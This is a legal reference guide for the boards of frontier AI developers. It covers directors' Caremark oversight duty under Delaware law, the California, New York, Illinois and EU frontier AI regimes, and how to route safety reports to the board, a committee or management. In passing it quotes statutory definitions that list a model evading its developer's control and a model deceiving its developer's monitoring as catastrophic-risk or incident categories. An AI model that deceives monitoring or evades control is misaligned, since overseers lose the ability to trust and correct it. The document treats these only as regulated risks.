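# Board reporting on frontier AI laws: what directors should receive, when, and through which committee

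## The directors' oversight duty and the frontier AI laws in outline

Companies that build the most capable AI models are subject to new safety laws. The European Union's duties for these developers began to apply in August 2025 and California's in January 2026, and laws in New York and Illinois take effect on 1 January 2027. Under the corporate law of Delaware, where most large American companies are incorporated, directors can be personally liable if they make no good-faith effort to learn whether the company is obeying the laws most central to its business. An AI developer's board therefore needs dependable reports from managers on whether the company is carrying out its new safety duties.

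A corporation's stockholders elect the board of directors, which oversees the business and appoints officers, such as the chief executive and the general counsel, to run it from day to day. Most directors of a large company hold other jobs and meet a few times a year. The board can delegate part of its work to a committee, a smaller group of directors who examine one subject, such as accounts or safety, more closely than the full board has time to.

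If directors harm the corporation, the right to sue them belongs to the corporation, and the board ordinarily decides whether to use it. Because directors seldom choose to sue themselves, the law allows a stockholder to bring a derivative suit on the corporation's behalf, with any damages going to the corporation. Under Delaware law, the stockholder must either ask the board to sue first or plead specific facts showing that at least half of the directors could not judge such a request impartially, for instance because they face a substantial likelihood of liability themselves. Judges therefore usually weigh an oversight claim at the start of the case, before any witness has testified, based on the complaint and the company records behind it.

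### The duty to oversee

The duty takes its name from Caremark, a 1996 decision of the Delaware Court of Chancery, the state's specialist business court. Caremark International, a health-care company, had pleaded guilty to mail fraud after an investigation into payments to doctors who referred patients, and had paid about $250 million in fines and reimbursements. Stockholders sued the directors for failing to notice the misconduct. Chancellor William Allen approved a settlement under which the directors paid nothing, but he wrote that a board must try in good faith to ensure that the company has a reporting system that gives directors timely information about legal compliance. Directors could be liable only for "a sustained or systematic failure of the board to exercise oversight".

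The Delaware Supreme Court adopted this standard in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), and lawyers now call a suit on this ground a Caremark claim. The court described two ways for directors to breach the duty. Under the first prong, they "utterly failed to implement any reporting or information system or controls". Under the second prong, they had a system but consciously failed to monitor it. Both prongs require bad faith, which here means that the directors knew they were not doing their job, so even gross negligence is not enough.

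The facts of *Stone* show how much leeway this gives directors. The directors of AmSouth, a bank, won even though the bank had paid $50 million in fines and penalties because its staff did not report suspicious transactions to the authorities. A consultant's report showed that the bank had a compliance officer, a compliance department and regular reports to the board, and the court would not infer bad faith from the system's failure.

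Allen gave a practical reason for so demanding a test. He argued that it would make qualified people more willing to serve as directors, while the threat of liability would still press them to make an honest effort. *Stone* added a doctrinal reason, that a director who knowingly neglects the job is disloyal to the company. That reasoning also affects who pays damages. Delaware corporations may put a clause in their charter, the founding document, that frees directors from damages for breaching the duty of care, and nearly all large companies have one. But Section 102(b)(7) of the state's corporation law does not allow the clause to cover breaches of the duty of loyalty or acts not in good faith, so it does not protect directors from liability for an oversight failure. The corporation may not reimburse a director who acted in bad faith either. Directors who lose a Caremark claim may therefore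 have to pay the damages themselves.

In a 2023 case about McDonald's, the Delaware Court of Chancery held that officers also owe the oversight duty, within the area each one runs. A head of safety who sees a serious problem and does not report it upward may therefore also face a claim.

Later decisions, especially those on the ice-cream maker Blue Bell (*Marchand*, 2019) and Boeing (2021), focused on mission-critical risk, meaning a compliance or safety risk so central to the business that the board must make a good-faith effort to monitor it. A company whose main product is a frontier model would struggle to argue that the risk of catastrophic harm from that model is not mission-critical.

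### The four regimes

The three state laws share most of their wording. New York and Illinois adopted the definitions in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) almost unchanged. The European Union's AI Act uses a different test and carries much larger fines.

| Regime | Companies | Start date | Authority | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations; most duties only if group revenue exceeds $500 million | 1 January 2026 | Office of Emergency Services takes filings; attorney general sues | $1 million per violation |
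| New York, RAISE Act | Same tests, for models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York | 1 January 2027 | DIGIT, an office in the Department of Financial Services; attorney general sues | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Same tests | 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties from 1 January 2028 | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security; attorney general sues | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |
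| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations | 2 August 2025; power to fine from 2 August 2026 | European Commission, through its AI Office | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Some published notes on New York's law still describe text that the legislature has replaced. The version passed in 2025 concerned harm to 100 or more people and developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) replaced that article with one close to California's. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, and the law-firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) treats it as the final version. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*, which describes the old text, gives maximum penalties of $10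 million and $30 million, ten times the present figures, although it warns that an amendment would probably lower them.

The duties in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* start on different dates. A large developer must file a disclosure statement from 1 January 2027, but the duty to publish a framework and the yearly independent audit begin a year later. The sections on transparency reports and incident reports have no separate start date, so they take effect with the Act. During 2027, a large developer's transparency report must therefore summarise assessments made under a framework that Illinois does not yet require. In practice, the developer should be able to use the framework it already publishes for California.

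In this reference a covered developer is one that meets the states' test for a "large frontier developer". That test has two parts:

- The developer has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. The count includes later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications as well as the original training run.
- The developer and its affiliates together had gross revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year.

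Because the revenue test is based on a completed year, a company can work out each January whether it meets the test. The EU test has no revenue floor, and its computing threshold is one-tenth of California's, so a developer can have duties under EU law but none under California law.

The state laws target catastrophic risk, which is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or, had a human done it, to murder, assault, extortion or theft; or evading the control of its developer or user. The definition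 excludes information already available elsewhere in much the same form, lawful activity of the federal government, and harm from a combination of software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. A fall in share value does not count as property damage.

Some duties apply to every frontier developer, whatever its revenue. It must publish a basic transparency report (release date, languages, intended uses and similar facts) when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. It must also report critical safety incidents and must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The four kinds of critical safety incident include model theft that leads to injury and a model deceiving its developer's monitoring. California and Illinois also forbid developers to retaliate against covered employees, the staff responsible for assessing, managing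 or addressing the risk of such incidents, for reporting certain dangers or violations.

Only covered developers have the heavier duties. They must write, publish and follow a safety framework describing how they assess and manage catastrophic risk, and review it at least once a year. Their transparency reports must summarise the risk assessments for each model. They must also send the state an internal-use summary every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, covering any assessment of catastrophic risk from their own use of their models. California and Illinois require an anonymous internal channel for covered employees, New York and Illinois require a disclosure statement about ownership, and Illinois requires the audit. The main penalty clauses in all three states also apply only to large developers. A smaller frontier developer that fails to report an incident breaks the law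 but faces no civil penalty under those clauses.

The framework duty in all three states requires a company to "comply with" its own published safety policy, and those may be the most consequential words for directors. A company that departs from its policy now breaks the law, whereas before it would only have broken a promise. An internal report of such a departure therefore gives the board notice of a possible legal violation, the kind of warning on which claims under the second prong depend.

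The state penalties are small compared with the revenue of the companies that would pay them. For a company at the $500 million revenue threshold, California's maximum for one violation is about 0.2% of a year's revenue. The European maximum for a company with $20 billion in turnover would be $600 million. Neither maximum limits what directors could owe in a derivative suit, where damages are based on the corporation's whole loss, including lost business and the cost of an incident.

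The state AI laws also do not bar a stockholder's Caremark suit. New York's law and the engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* create no private right of action, and in California only the attorney general can recover the civil penalty. But a Caremark claim arises under Delaware's law of directors' duties, and each of the three AI laws has a clause preserving rights and remedies under existing law.

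### Which board is responsible

The state laws bind the "person" that trained the model or began to train it. The revenue test includes the revenue of affiliates, meaning companies under common control, so a laboratory with little income of its own can be a covered developer because of its parent company's revenue.

In a corporate group, the developer may be a subsidiary, while the investors who could bring a Caremark claim hold shares in the parent. Google, which develops the Gemini models, belongs to Alphabet, a Delaware corporation with public stockholders. Their oversight claim would be against Alphabet's directors, whichever company in the group had trained the model, so reports need to reach the parent's board. The subsidiary's board needs them too, because California law requires a covered developer to share employee disclosures every quarter with its own officers and directors. Read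 literally, that means the directors of the entity that trained the model. The safe course is to send the same material to both boards and have each record its receipt.

A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must balance stockholders' financial interests against a stated public benefit and the interests of people the company materially affects. These directors owe the same duty of loyalty as any other directors, including the oversight duty. Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation. A separate body, its Long-Term Benefit Trust, can elect directors, but the oversight duty remains with the board.

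OpenAI is a harder case because it has two boards. Under the structure it announced in October 2025, a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the directors of OpenAI Group PBC, the Delaware company that runs the business. The Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a model's release, belongs to the Foundation's board. Most directors sat on both boards at the time, but a warning to the committee does not formally reach the Group board until someone takes it there, and minutes of a Foundation meeting are weak evidence of what the Group's directors did.

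Courts generally apply the law of the state of incorporation to directors' duties. Microsoft is incorporated in Washington, and SpaceX, which announced its acquisition of the AI developer xAI in February 2026, is incorporated in Texas. Delaware decisions may persuade judges in those states but do not bind them. Since 2025, Texas has let certain corporations require a minimum shareholding of up to 3% before a stockholder may bring a derivative suit. The AI laws apply regardless of the state of incorporation. According to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, the location of a company's headquarters does not determine whether New York's law covers it.

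The same guide advises developers to write a coverage memorandum recording how they classified each model, their computing assumptions, affiliate revenue, links to New York and any exceptions. Directors should see that memorandum. It should also name the legal entity that trains each model and the board that oversees that entity.

### Federal law

No federal measure had displaced the three state laws by early December 2026. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the main attempts over the previous year were an executive order, a White House framework and a proposed statement from the Federal Trade Commission, none of them a statute. The order, dated 11 December 2025, told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also cut off certain broadband funds to states with "onerous"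 AI laws. In October 2026 the Justice Department merged that task force, with its staff and open matters, into a larger one, as ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse* reported. The department sued over Colorado's AI Act, a separate law on a different subject, but Colorado rewrote the act before any court ruled.

Congress could change which state duties apply. The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced on 23 July 2026, would in its original form bar states from placing new substantive obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting, which cover most of what the three state laws require. On 19 November Trahan released an outline under which more protective state laws would survive (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). Obernolte had not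 agreed to the changes, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Boards should plan for the state duties as enacted and ask counsel to report any change in the bill, because SB 53 provides that it does not apply to the extent that federal law preempts it.

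## What Delaware courts have looked for in a board reporting system

Neither Delaware's legislature nor its courts have published a list of what a board reporting system must contain, so directors have to work from judicial opinions. Most of these opinions come from the start of a case, when the judge accepts the specific facts alleged in the complaint as true and draws reasonable inferences in the stockholder's favour. They therefore show what kinds of allegations look like bad faith, but they rarely establish what happened in the boardroom.

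None of the leading cases concerns AI. They involved companies that made ice cream, aircraft, software and drugs, so any implications for an AI developer are inferences. As of March 2026, no court had held that the safety of self-improving AI systems is mission-critical, and no stockholder had brought a case, according to *The Ungovernable Machine*, a Stanford Law School post.

### Blue Bell: controls that stopped at management

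Blue Bell Creameries made almost nothing but ice cream. In early 2015, a listeria outbreak forced it to recall every product, shut all its plants and lay off more than a third of its workforce. Eight people fell ill and three died. A stockholder obtained the board's records and sued.

The Court of Chancery dismissed the case. Blue Bell had a sanitation manual, an outside laboratory testing for contamination, and managers who regularly told the board about operations. The trial judge thought the stockholder was complaining that these controls had worked badly, which is not a ground for a Caremark claim.

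The Delaware Supreme Court reversed. Chief Justice Strine (2019), in *Marchand v. Barnhill*, agreed that courts should not grade a board's system after the fact, but every control the directors had pointed to belonged to management. He listed six pleaded facts which together supported an inference that the board had made no effort to set up a system of its own:

- No board committee dealt with food safety.
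- No regular process or protocol required managers to keep the board informed about food-safety practices, risks or reports.
- The board had no schedule, such as quarterly or twice a year, for considering food-safety risks.
- In a key period before the deaths, managers received reports that amounted to red or at least yellow flags, and the minutes contained no evidence that the board heard of them.
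- Managers gave the board some favourable information about food safety, but not the important reports that presented a very different picture.
- Nothing in the records of board meetings suggested regular discussion of food safety.

The minutes show that Blue Bell's directors received one-sided information. The company had five positive tests for listeria in 2013 and ten in 2014. In April 2014 the directors briefly discussed two plants and heard about a good report from a Texas environmental regulator. In September they heard that an outside sanitation audit had gone well, which was the only board-level mention of food safety before the recall. The board met on 19 February 2015, six days after the company learned that Texas health officials had found listeria in its samples, but did not discuss the finding.

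The directors argued that managers had regularly briefed them on "operational issues". Strine replied that if this were enough, the oversight duty would be a "chimera", because managers probably discuss some operational issue at every board meeting of every company. Such briefings therefore could not show that the directors had tried to learn about this particular risk. The case also shows the risk of letting managers choose what to report, because the directors heard about the good audit but not about the positive tests. If managers must deliver all test results each quarter, directors can at least notice when a report is missing.

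The directors also pointed out that regulators inspected the plants and that the company had to obey food-safety law. Strine answered that such routine requirements are not typically aimed at the board, so compliance showed only that managers were nominally following the rules. An AI company's directors should expect a similar answer if they rely on its published safety framework or its filings with California's Office of Emergency Services, because managers can prepare both without any director reading them. However, California's requirement to share employee disclosures with directors every quarter does reach the board.

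### Boeing: a committee without the central risk

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn allowed claims under both prongs to go forward in *In re Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (2021). The D&O Diary's *Del Court Substantially Denies Boeing Duty of Oversight Claim Dismissal Motion* (2021) places the missing safety system before the first crash and the ignored red flags between the two crashes.

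Boeing's board had far more structure than Blue Bell's. It had five standing committees, and the audit committee handled risk and legal compliance, with regular reports from the executive in charge of internal governance. But no committee was responsible for overseeing airplane safety, and no committee charter mentioned it. A director who retired in 2011 had remarked that the board "doesn't have any tools to oversee" safety. From the development of the 737 MAX to its grounding in 2019, the audit committee never mentioned safety in connection with the aircraft or asked for a presentation on it. The committee concentrated on financial risk, and its yearly updates on compliance risk also left out airplane safety.

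An AI developer could easily repeat this arrangement by assigning "enterprise risk" to its audit committee and assuming that this covers catastrophic risk from its models. After Boeing, the safer course is to name the risk in the committee's charter and check that it appears on the committee's agenda.

A footnote in Zurn's 2021 opinion identifies six airlines whose boards had safety committees or controls, so a court may compare a board with its peers. In another footnote, Zurn noted that the stockholders had received more than 44,100 documents, totalling over 630,000 pages, and found it reasonable to infer that any information helpful to the directors but absent from those documents did not exist. If a board discusses safety but keeps no record, a court may therefore assume that the discussion never happened.

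### SolarWinds and Kandi: committees that did little

SolarWinds sells software for managing computer networks. Attackers tampered with its updates and used them to enter the networks of thousands of customers, including federal agencies. Stockholders complained that the full board never discussed cybersecurity between the company's stock-market listing in October 2018 and the disclosure of the attack in December 2020.

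The audit committee and the nominating and corporate governance committee were both responsible for cybersecurity, and managers briefed the governance committee on it in February 2019. Neither committee then reported on it to the full board. Vice Chancellor Sam Glasscock dismissed the claim in 2022, holding that poor reporting from a committee to the board is not the same as an utter failure to try to have a reporting system. The Delaware Supreme Court affirmed the dismissal in 2023.

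Glasscock's ruling also depended on the kind of risk. In a passage quoted in *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation* (Zurn, 2026), he wrote that without "statutory or regulatory obligations", deciding how much effort to put into preventing crimes by outsiders is a judgement about business risk. Delaware courts leave such judgements to directors. No Delaware court had imposed oversight liability solely for failing to monitor business risk, though he could imagine an extreme case.

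Courts have dismissed claims over other weak reporting systems too. Strine cites a 2015 ruling on General Motors, in which the Court of Chancery dismissed the claim even though the company's actions had led to customers' deaths. GM had a system for reporting risk to its board, and the stockholders argued that it should have had a better one.

In *Hughes v. Hu* (2020), by contrast, the court let the claim go forward. Kandi Technologies, a maker of electric-vehicle parts, had an audit committee and an outside auditor, but the court refused to treat their existence alone as a defence. The committee met irregularly and briefly, mostly when federal securities rules required it, and Kandi later had to restate three years of accounts. According to Stanford Law School, the committee had for years received warnings about a weakness in financial reporting and about irregular transactions with related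 parties (people or companies connected to Kandi's insiders), and had failed to act.

Both companies had a committee that did little about the relevant risk. But Kandi's directors had received repeated warnings, and their committee was supposed to oversee financial reporting, which the law regulates in detail. SolarWinds' directors could say that no statute specified how the company should protect itself from hackers. A covered developer is now closer to Kandi on that point, because the state AI laws impose specific safety duties on it. A single safety briefing in two years would be a much weaker defence for its directors than it was for SolarWinds' directors.

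### The system Boeing built after the crashes

The first lawsuit settled for a $237.5 million payment to Boeing and governance reforms. Boeing created an independent Aerospace Safety Committee, promised that at least three directors would have expertise in aviation, engineering or product safety, and separated the roles of chief executive and board chair. In January 2024, a panel called a door plug blew off a 737 MAX in flight because workers had not replaced four bolts. Stockholders sued again, and Zurn dismissed the case in August 2026.

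The second suit relied on red flags and on production targets that the stockholders called unsafe, so the ruling does not decide a first-prong claim. It does contain an unusually full description of what a board received:

| Report | Recipient | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial airplanes update | Full board, every meeting | Safety and quality risks linked to performance and production targets |
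| Global aerospace safety update | Full board, twice a year | Safety initiatives, presented by the chief aerospace safety officer |
| Risk register report | Aerospace Safety Committee | Measurements and remedies for individual safety risks |
| In-service safety report | Aerospace Safety Committee | Recent incidents, their causes and Boeing's response |
| Safety management report | Aerospace Safety Committee | Progress on the safety system, including the channel for employees' concerns |
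| Special attention report | Aerospace Safety Committee | Matters needing directors' attention, such as the amount of repair work |
| Compliance risk report | Audit committee, yearly | Main compliance risks and efforts to reduce them |

Boeing's Aerospace Safety Committee met at least 23 times between January 2022 and July 2024, or about once every six weeks. The company aimed to tell directors about significant incidents within 24 hours or as soon as reasonably practicable. The committee met within a day of the door-plug accident. A factory inspection took place less than two weeks later, and some committee members were due to join it.

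Boeing's manufacturing still had problems despite all this. After the accident, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) identified 97 alleged instances of noncompliance. The board's papers had described a persistent problem with "stamping", in which workers wrongly certified that they had completed a step. According to the 2023 compliance report, the rate of wrong certifications had stayed steady since 2021 and the company's remedies had not yet produced meaningful improvement. Zurn still saw managers actively working on the risk, because the reports also described new training, analysis of causes and better tools. If the reports had described the same problem but no response, the result might well have been different.

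The stockholders filled 95 pages of their complaint with items from board papers and called nearly all of them red flags. Zurn objected that treating the items this way would turn thorough reporting into evidence of disloyalty. A red flag must put directors on notice of illegality or serious harm to the company and be closely enough connected to the harm that followed. Many of the items concerned business risks, such as an inexperienced workforce, or had nothing to do with the missing bolts.

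### Rulings in 2025 and 2026

Courts have let several oversight claims proceed since the start of 2025, but none of those rulings changes the first-prong test. The most relevant ruling involves Teligent, a drug company that went bankrupt. In September 2025 the Delaware Court of Chancery refused to dismiss oversight claims against its directors and two officers. Jenner & Block's *Delaware Court Denies Dismissal of Caremark Oversight Claims in Teligent Case* describes allegations that the directors and officers failed to set up and maintain systems for overseeing compliance with Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rules, a risk central to the business.

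Teligent's directors were easier to sue than most directors. A bankruptcy administrator had caused the company's successor to sue in its own name, so the plaintiff did not have to show that the board was unfit to decide whether to sue. The plaintiff also had complete access to the company's records, including emails between managers. The court said the outcome was unsurprising given these advantages. A stockholder with only a limited set of board papers would find it harder to bring such a case.

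The ruling also separates the two prongs more clearly than most. The court dismissed the red-flag claims against Teligent's directors but allowed the claim that they had no adequate reporting system (Sidley, 2026). Potter Anderson's *Giuliano v. Grenfell-Gardner et al* gives the reason: the stronger the evidence that a company had no reporting system, the harder it is to infer that warnings reached the board.

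Two other rulings extend the duty to overdraft fees and workplace sexual misconduct. Stanisci's *Delaware Court of Chancery Sustains Caremark Claims in Shareholder Derivative Action* discusses Regions Financial, a bank that paid $191 million over unlawful overdraft fees. The stockholder alleged, among other things, that the directors did not set up oversight in time. In January 2026 the court sustained claims over sexual misconduct at eXp, a property brokerage. According to Akin's *Delaware Court of Chancery Rules Workplace Sexual Misconduct Oversight Failures Can Support Shareholder Breach of Fiduciary Duty Claims*, it was enough to allege that directors and officers had ignored red flags or had failed to set up effective reporting once they knew of the accusations.

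The Blue Bell litigation produced the first Caremark trial, which ended in late March 2026. *Chancery Gets Curveball in Novel Caremark Trial* (Bloomberg Law, 2 April 2026), published before any judgment, called a win for the directors highly probable, although their testimony about the company's reporting system had surprised the court. A judgment for them would show how hard it is to prove bad faith at trial, but it would not by itself undo *Marchand*, which concerned only what a complaint must allege.

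### Features of a reporting system

Strine stressed that boards have wide discretion in designing their reporting systems. The features below come from the decisions above, and their application to AI developers is untested.

Courts have treated these features as necessary:

1. The board makes an effort of its own to monitor the company's central compliance risk. Management's controls do not count as the board's effort (Blue Bell), and neither does a general risk committee that never takes up the subject (Boeing in 2021).
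2. Directors have some regular means of learning about that risk which does not depend on managers choosing to mention it. A relevant committee, a protocol requiring reports, or the board's use of outside monitors, auditors or consultants has usually defeated a first-prong claim, and no decision requires all of them.
3. Directors actually use the system. A committee has to meet and follow up on what it learns (Kandi). SolarWinds survived with very little activity, but no specific legal duty governed the risk there.

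These are prudent, and no decision makes any one of them compulsory:

4. A committee charter names the risk. The full board may do the work instead, but the lack of a responsible committee counted against the directors of both Blue Bell and Boeing.
5. The board or committee considers the risk on fixed dates, at least twice a year and preferably every quarter.
6. A written protocol lists the reports that managers must deliver, whether the results are good or bad.
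7. The committee reports to the full board. SolarWinds' committees did not, and the directors won, but this was the weakest part of their defence.
8. Managers must notify directors of serious incidents between meetings, within a set time.
9. Each report on a problem states what managers are doing about it and whether the remedy is working. Such reports helped Boeing's directors in 2026 even where the remedies had achieved little.
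10. Some directors can understand the technical material.
11. Outside auditors report to directors in person or in full. At Blue Bell a manager relayed one sentence about a favourable audit.
12. Minutes and board papers record what directors received and discussed. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Weil Gotshal Discusses Boeing Decision and Board Oversight of Product Safety Risks* (2021) suggests that for litigation this may matter even more than the oversight itself.

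### Whether the legal minimum is enough

After reading the SolarWinds decision, a director could reasonably ask why a company should build an elaborate reporting system, since one committee with the right charter and an occasional briefing might be enough to defeat a first-prong claim. Larkin, Bookout and Bannon (2026) note in *Delaware Court of Chancery Dismisses Caremark Board Oversight Claim Against Boeing* that bad faith remains difficult to plead even after events that make headlines. A detailed system also takes up directors' time and produces documents that stockholders can later quote against them.

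Much of this is correct as a statement about liability. The cases don't oblige a developer to copy Boeing's seven reports, and a company with one main product and a small board could manage with fewer. But SolarWinds is a poor model for a covered developer. Zurn quotes an earlier decision that says, "Business risks are shades of gray; legal compliance risks are black and white." A developer's choice of safety threshold would probably count as a business judgement, but whether it then followed its published framework is a question of legal compliance, and directors have no discretion to let the company knowingly break the law.

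Aiming for the minimum is also risky because a board cannot predict how a judge will view a thin record. SolarWinds' directors won their motion to dismiss and Kandi's lost theirs, though each company had a committee that had done little. Losing at that stage can lead to an expensive settlement, such as Boeing's for $237.5 million, even if the directors might have won at trial. A fuller reporting system can help directors get the case dismissed early. A memorandum by the law firm Wachtell Lipton, summarised in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Wachtell Lipton Discusses Delaware Chancery Decision Reaffirming That Caremark Liability Turns on Bad Faith* (2026), calls a documented good-faith effort "a bulwark" against Caremark liability.

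The worry about producing quotable documents has some basis. Sarah Abrams, head of claims at the insurer Baleen Specialty, predicted in October 2025 that internal complaints under SB 53 could supply a paper trail for Caremark suits. But those complaints will exist whether or not the board has a good reporting system, and Zurn refused to treat ordinary risk reports as red flags merely because there were many of them. The greater danger is that directors receive a report of a specific legal breach and don't respond. Keeping that report from them would prevent a claim that they ignored a red flag, but it would support a claim that they failed to set up a reporting system.

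Boeing's directors defeated the Caremark claim in 2026, but a federal court had already allowed claims that the company misled investors about its safety oversight. A covered developer's published safety statements create a similar legal risk, in addition to the risk of oversight suits. Directors need reliable reports to know whether those statements are true.

### A board that was never told about SB 53

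The Stanford Law School post compares a board whose lawyers never told it that SB 53 created obligations with one that was told and ignored them. It argues that both have a governance problem, but "only the second has a bad faith problem".

There is a serious argument for this, because bad faith requires knowledge, and directors can hardly knowingly disregard an obligation they have never heard of. The argument holds for claims under the second prong. It fits the dismissal of the red-flag claims against Teligent's directors, because directors cannot ignore a warning that never reached them.

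The first prong, however, covers directors who never arranged to be told about a risk. Blue Bell's directors did not receive the listeria reports, which counted against them as evidence that they had made no effort to stay informed about a risk they must have known was central to an ice-cream company. The claim that survived against Teligent's directors was of the same kind. The same post says elsewhere that a court asks whether the board ensured that it would be told about a risk. Its sentence about SB 53 is therefore too broad, because it would let the general counsel protect directors by keeping them uninformed.

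An uninformed board would still have a defence if it had tried in good faith to stay informed. Suppose a developer's safety committee meets every quarter, receives test results and asks about legal compliance, but counsel overlooks that SB 53 also covers the company's internal use of its models. The directors would have missed an obligation, perhaps through carelessness, but a plaintiff would struggle to show that they had made no good-faith effort. The post's claim works for that board, but not for one with no committee, schedule or required reports on safety. Those directors could hardly say they did not know that safety was central to a company building frontier models.

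## Which matters go to the full board, a committee or management

The state AI laws almost never mention directors, but California requires companies to share employee disclosures with them every quarter, and the engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's Act has a matching rule. For every other duty, the company chooses who does the work and who is told about it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the laws of California, New York and Illinois "substantially harmonized", so one allocation of duties can serve all three, with additions for the European Union.

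The company should put the allocation in writing, because outsiders will examine it. From 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's Act requires a covered developer to hire an independent auditor each year to assess its internal controls, including how it has designated and empowered the senior staff responsible for compliance.

Publishing the allocation carries a risk, however. The safety framework has to describe the company's internal governance practices, and those descriptions then bind the company. If the framework says a board committee reviews every model before release, releasing one without that review breaks the law. The framework should describe only arrangements the company is sure to keep. Finer detail belongs in internal documents, such as the charter that sets out a committee's powers and duties.

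### Sorting the duties

The general counsel and the head of safety (here, the executive who runs risk assessment) can use four questions to assign each duty to the full board, a committee or management. Directors then approve the assignments.

1. Does the duty involve a choice that directors should make themselves, such as how much risk the company accepts or who audits management's work? If so, it needs a directors' decision.
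2. Could compliance slip for months without anyone outside the responsible team noticing? If so, directors need a regular report.
3. Could something happen that directors would learn about too late if managers waited for the next meeting? If so, it needs immediate notice. Danger to life, a filing deadline of a few days and credible evidence of a legal violation all belong here.
4. Is the answer to all of these no? Then managers handle the duty and report to directors only when something goes wrong.

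A single duty can require more than one kind of report. Directors should approve the safety framework because it sets the level of risk the company will accept. They also need regular reports on whether staff are following the framework, and immediate notice of a serious departure from it.

The Illinois disclosure statement is much simpler. It lists the company's names, offices, large owners and three contact people, and the company renews it every year or when the facts change. Filing it takes little judgement, so directors need to hear about it only if a statement is late or false. The engrossed text sets a penalty of $1,000 a day for either.

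The size of a penalty is a poor guide to which violations directors should hear about. Managers should report even a violation with a small penalty if it continues after they discover it.

If management reports only when something goes wrong, silence can mean either that all is well or that nobody checked. Blue Bell's directors heard nothing about the positive listeria tests. The remedy is for the responsible officer to sign a short statement each quarter confirming that the company met every duty in this group. Directors don't have to read the filings themselves, and the committee's secretary will notice a missing signature.

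### Who owns each duty

Each duty needs a named officer who can explain to directors what happened. If two officers share a duty, the table should show how they divide it. The allocation below assumes a board with a dedicated safety committee. The directors' roles in it are recommendations, except for the quarterly sharing of employee disclosures.

| Duty | Accountable officer | Committee's role | Full board's role |
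|---|---|---|---|
| Write and revise the safety framework | Head of safety | Reviews drafts and recommends approval | Approves it each year and before any material change |
| Follow the safety framework | Head of safety | Receives a quarterly compliance report and immediate notice of serious departures | Reviews the company's response to serious departures |
| Assess models and publish transparency reports | Head of safety | Reviews the results before release if a model reaches a new risk threshold | Decides if the committee and the chief executive disagree about release |
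| File internal-use summaries | Head of safety | Receives each summary and the assessment behind it | Hears about material changes in risk |
| Respond to and report critical safety incidents and EU serious incidents | Head of research or product for the response; general counsel for filings | Receives immediate notice | Receives notice of every incident that the company reports |
| Undergo the Illinois audit | Head of internal audit | Chooses the auditor, meets it privately and follows up its findings | Receives the full audit report |
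| Make accurate public statements about catastrophic risk | General counsel | Compares the main published claims with internal reports once a year | Hears about any material correction |
| Run the employee disclosure channel | General counsel | Reviews disclosures and investigations | Receives disclosures and responses every quarter |
| File disclosure statements in New York and Illinois | General counsel | Hears about late or false filings | None, unless the company is operating without a current statement |
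| Give Model Reports to the EU's AI Office | Head of safety | Receives each report and material update | Hears about material changes in risk |
| Provide staff, money and computing power for safety | Chief executive | Advises on whether they are sufficient | Approves them with the annual budget |

A signatory of the EU's Code of Practice uses a Model Report to explain why it considers a model's risks acceptable. The last row also comes from the Code. The state laws set no budget for safety, but a company without enough staff or computing power for its tests would struggle to follow its framework.

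The table does not require the full board to approve every model. A developer may release several versions a year, and directors who approved each one would soon be relying on management's summary and recommendation. They can contribute more when a model first reaches a risk threshold or when the people responsible disagree.

The same trigger for committee review should also apply to extensive use of a model inside the company, even before public release. Illinois requires the framework to cover decisions on such use, and a dangerous model can cause harm internally before any customer sees it.

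### What the EU Code and the White House accord ask of a board

Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice accept more detailed rules about who does what. The Safety and Security chapter in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) concerns systemic risk, meaning large-scale harm from the most capable general-purpose AI models (GPAI). Commitment 8 requires signatories to assign four responsibilities:

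| Responsibility | What it involves | Who can hold it under the Code's model arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Supervising how the company assesses and reduces systemic risk | A board committee, such as a risk or audit committee, or a suitable independent body |
| Ownership | Managing the risks and the response to serious incidents | Executives who run research, product or similar core work |
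| Support and monitoring | Helping and checking the risk owners, including by carrying out risk assessments | At least one executive with no responsibility for that core work |
| Assurance | Advising the board or independent body on whether the company's processes are adequate | A head of internal audit or similar person, with an internal audit function and outside help as appropriate |

A signatory that adopts the whole arrangement, as appropriate for its risks, is presumed to have assigned responsibilities properly. If it chooses another structure, it has to show that the structure meets the commitment. The Code itself is also optional. The EU Artificial Intelligence Act's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that providers can use other suitable methods to show that they comply with the AI Act.

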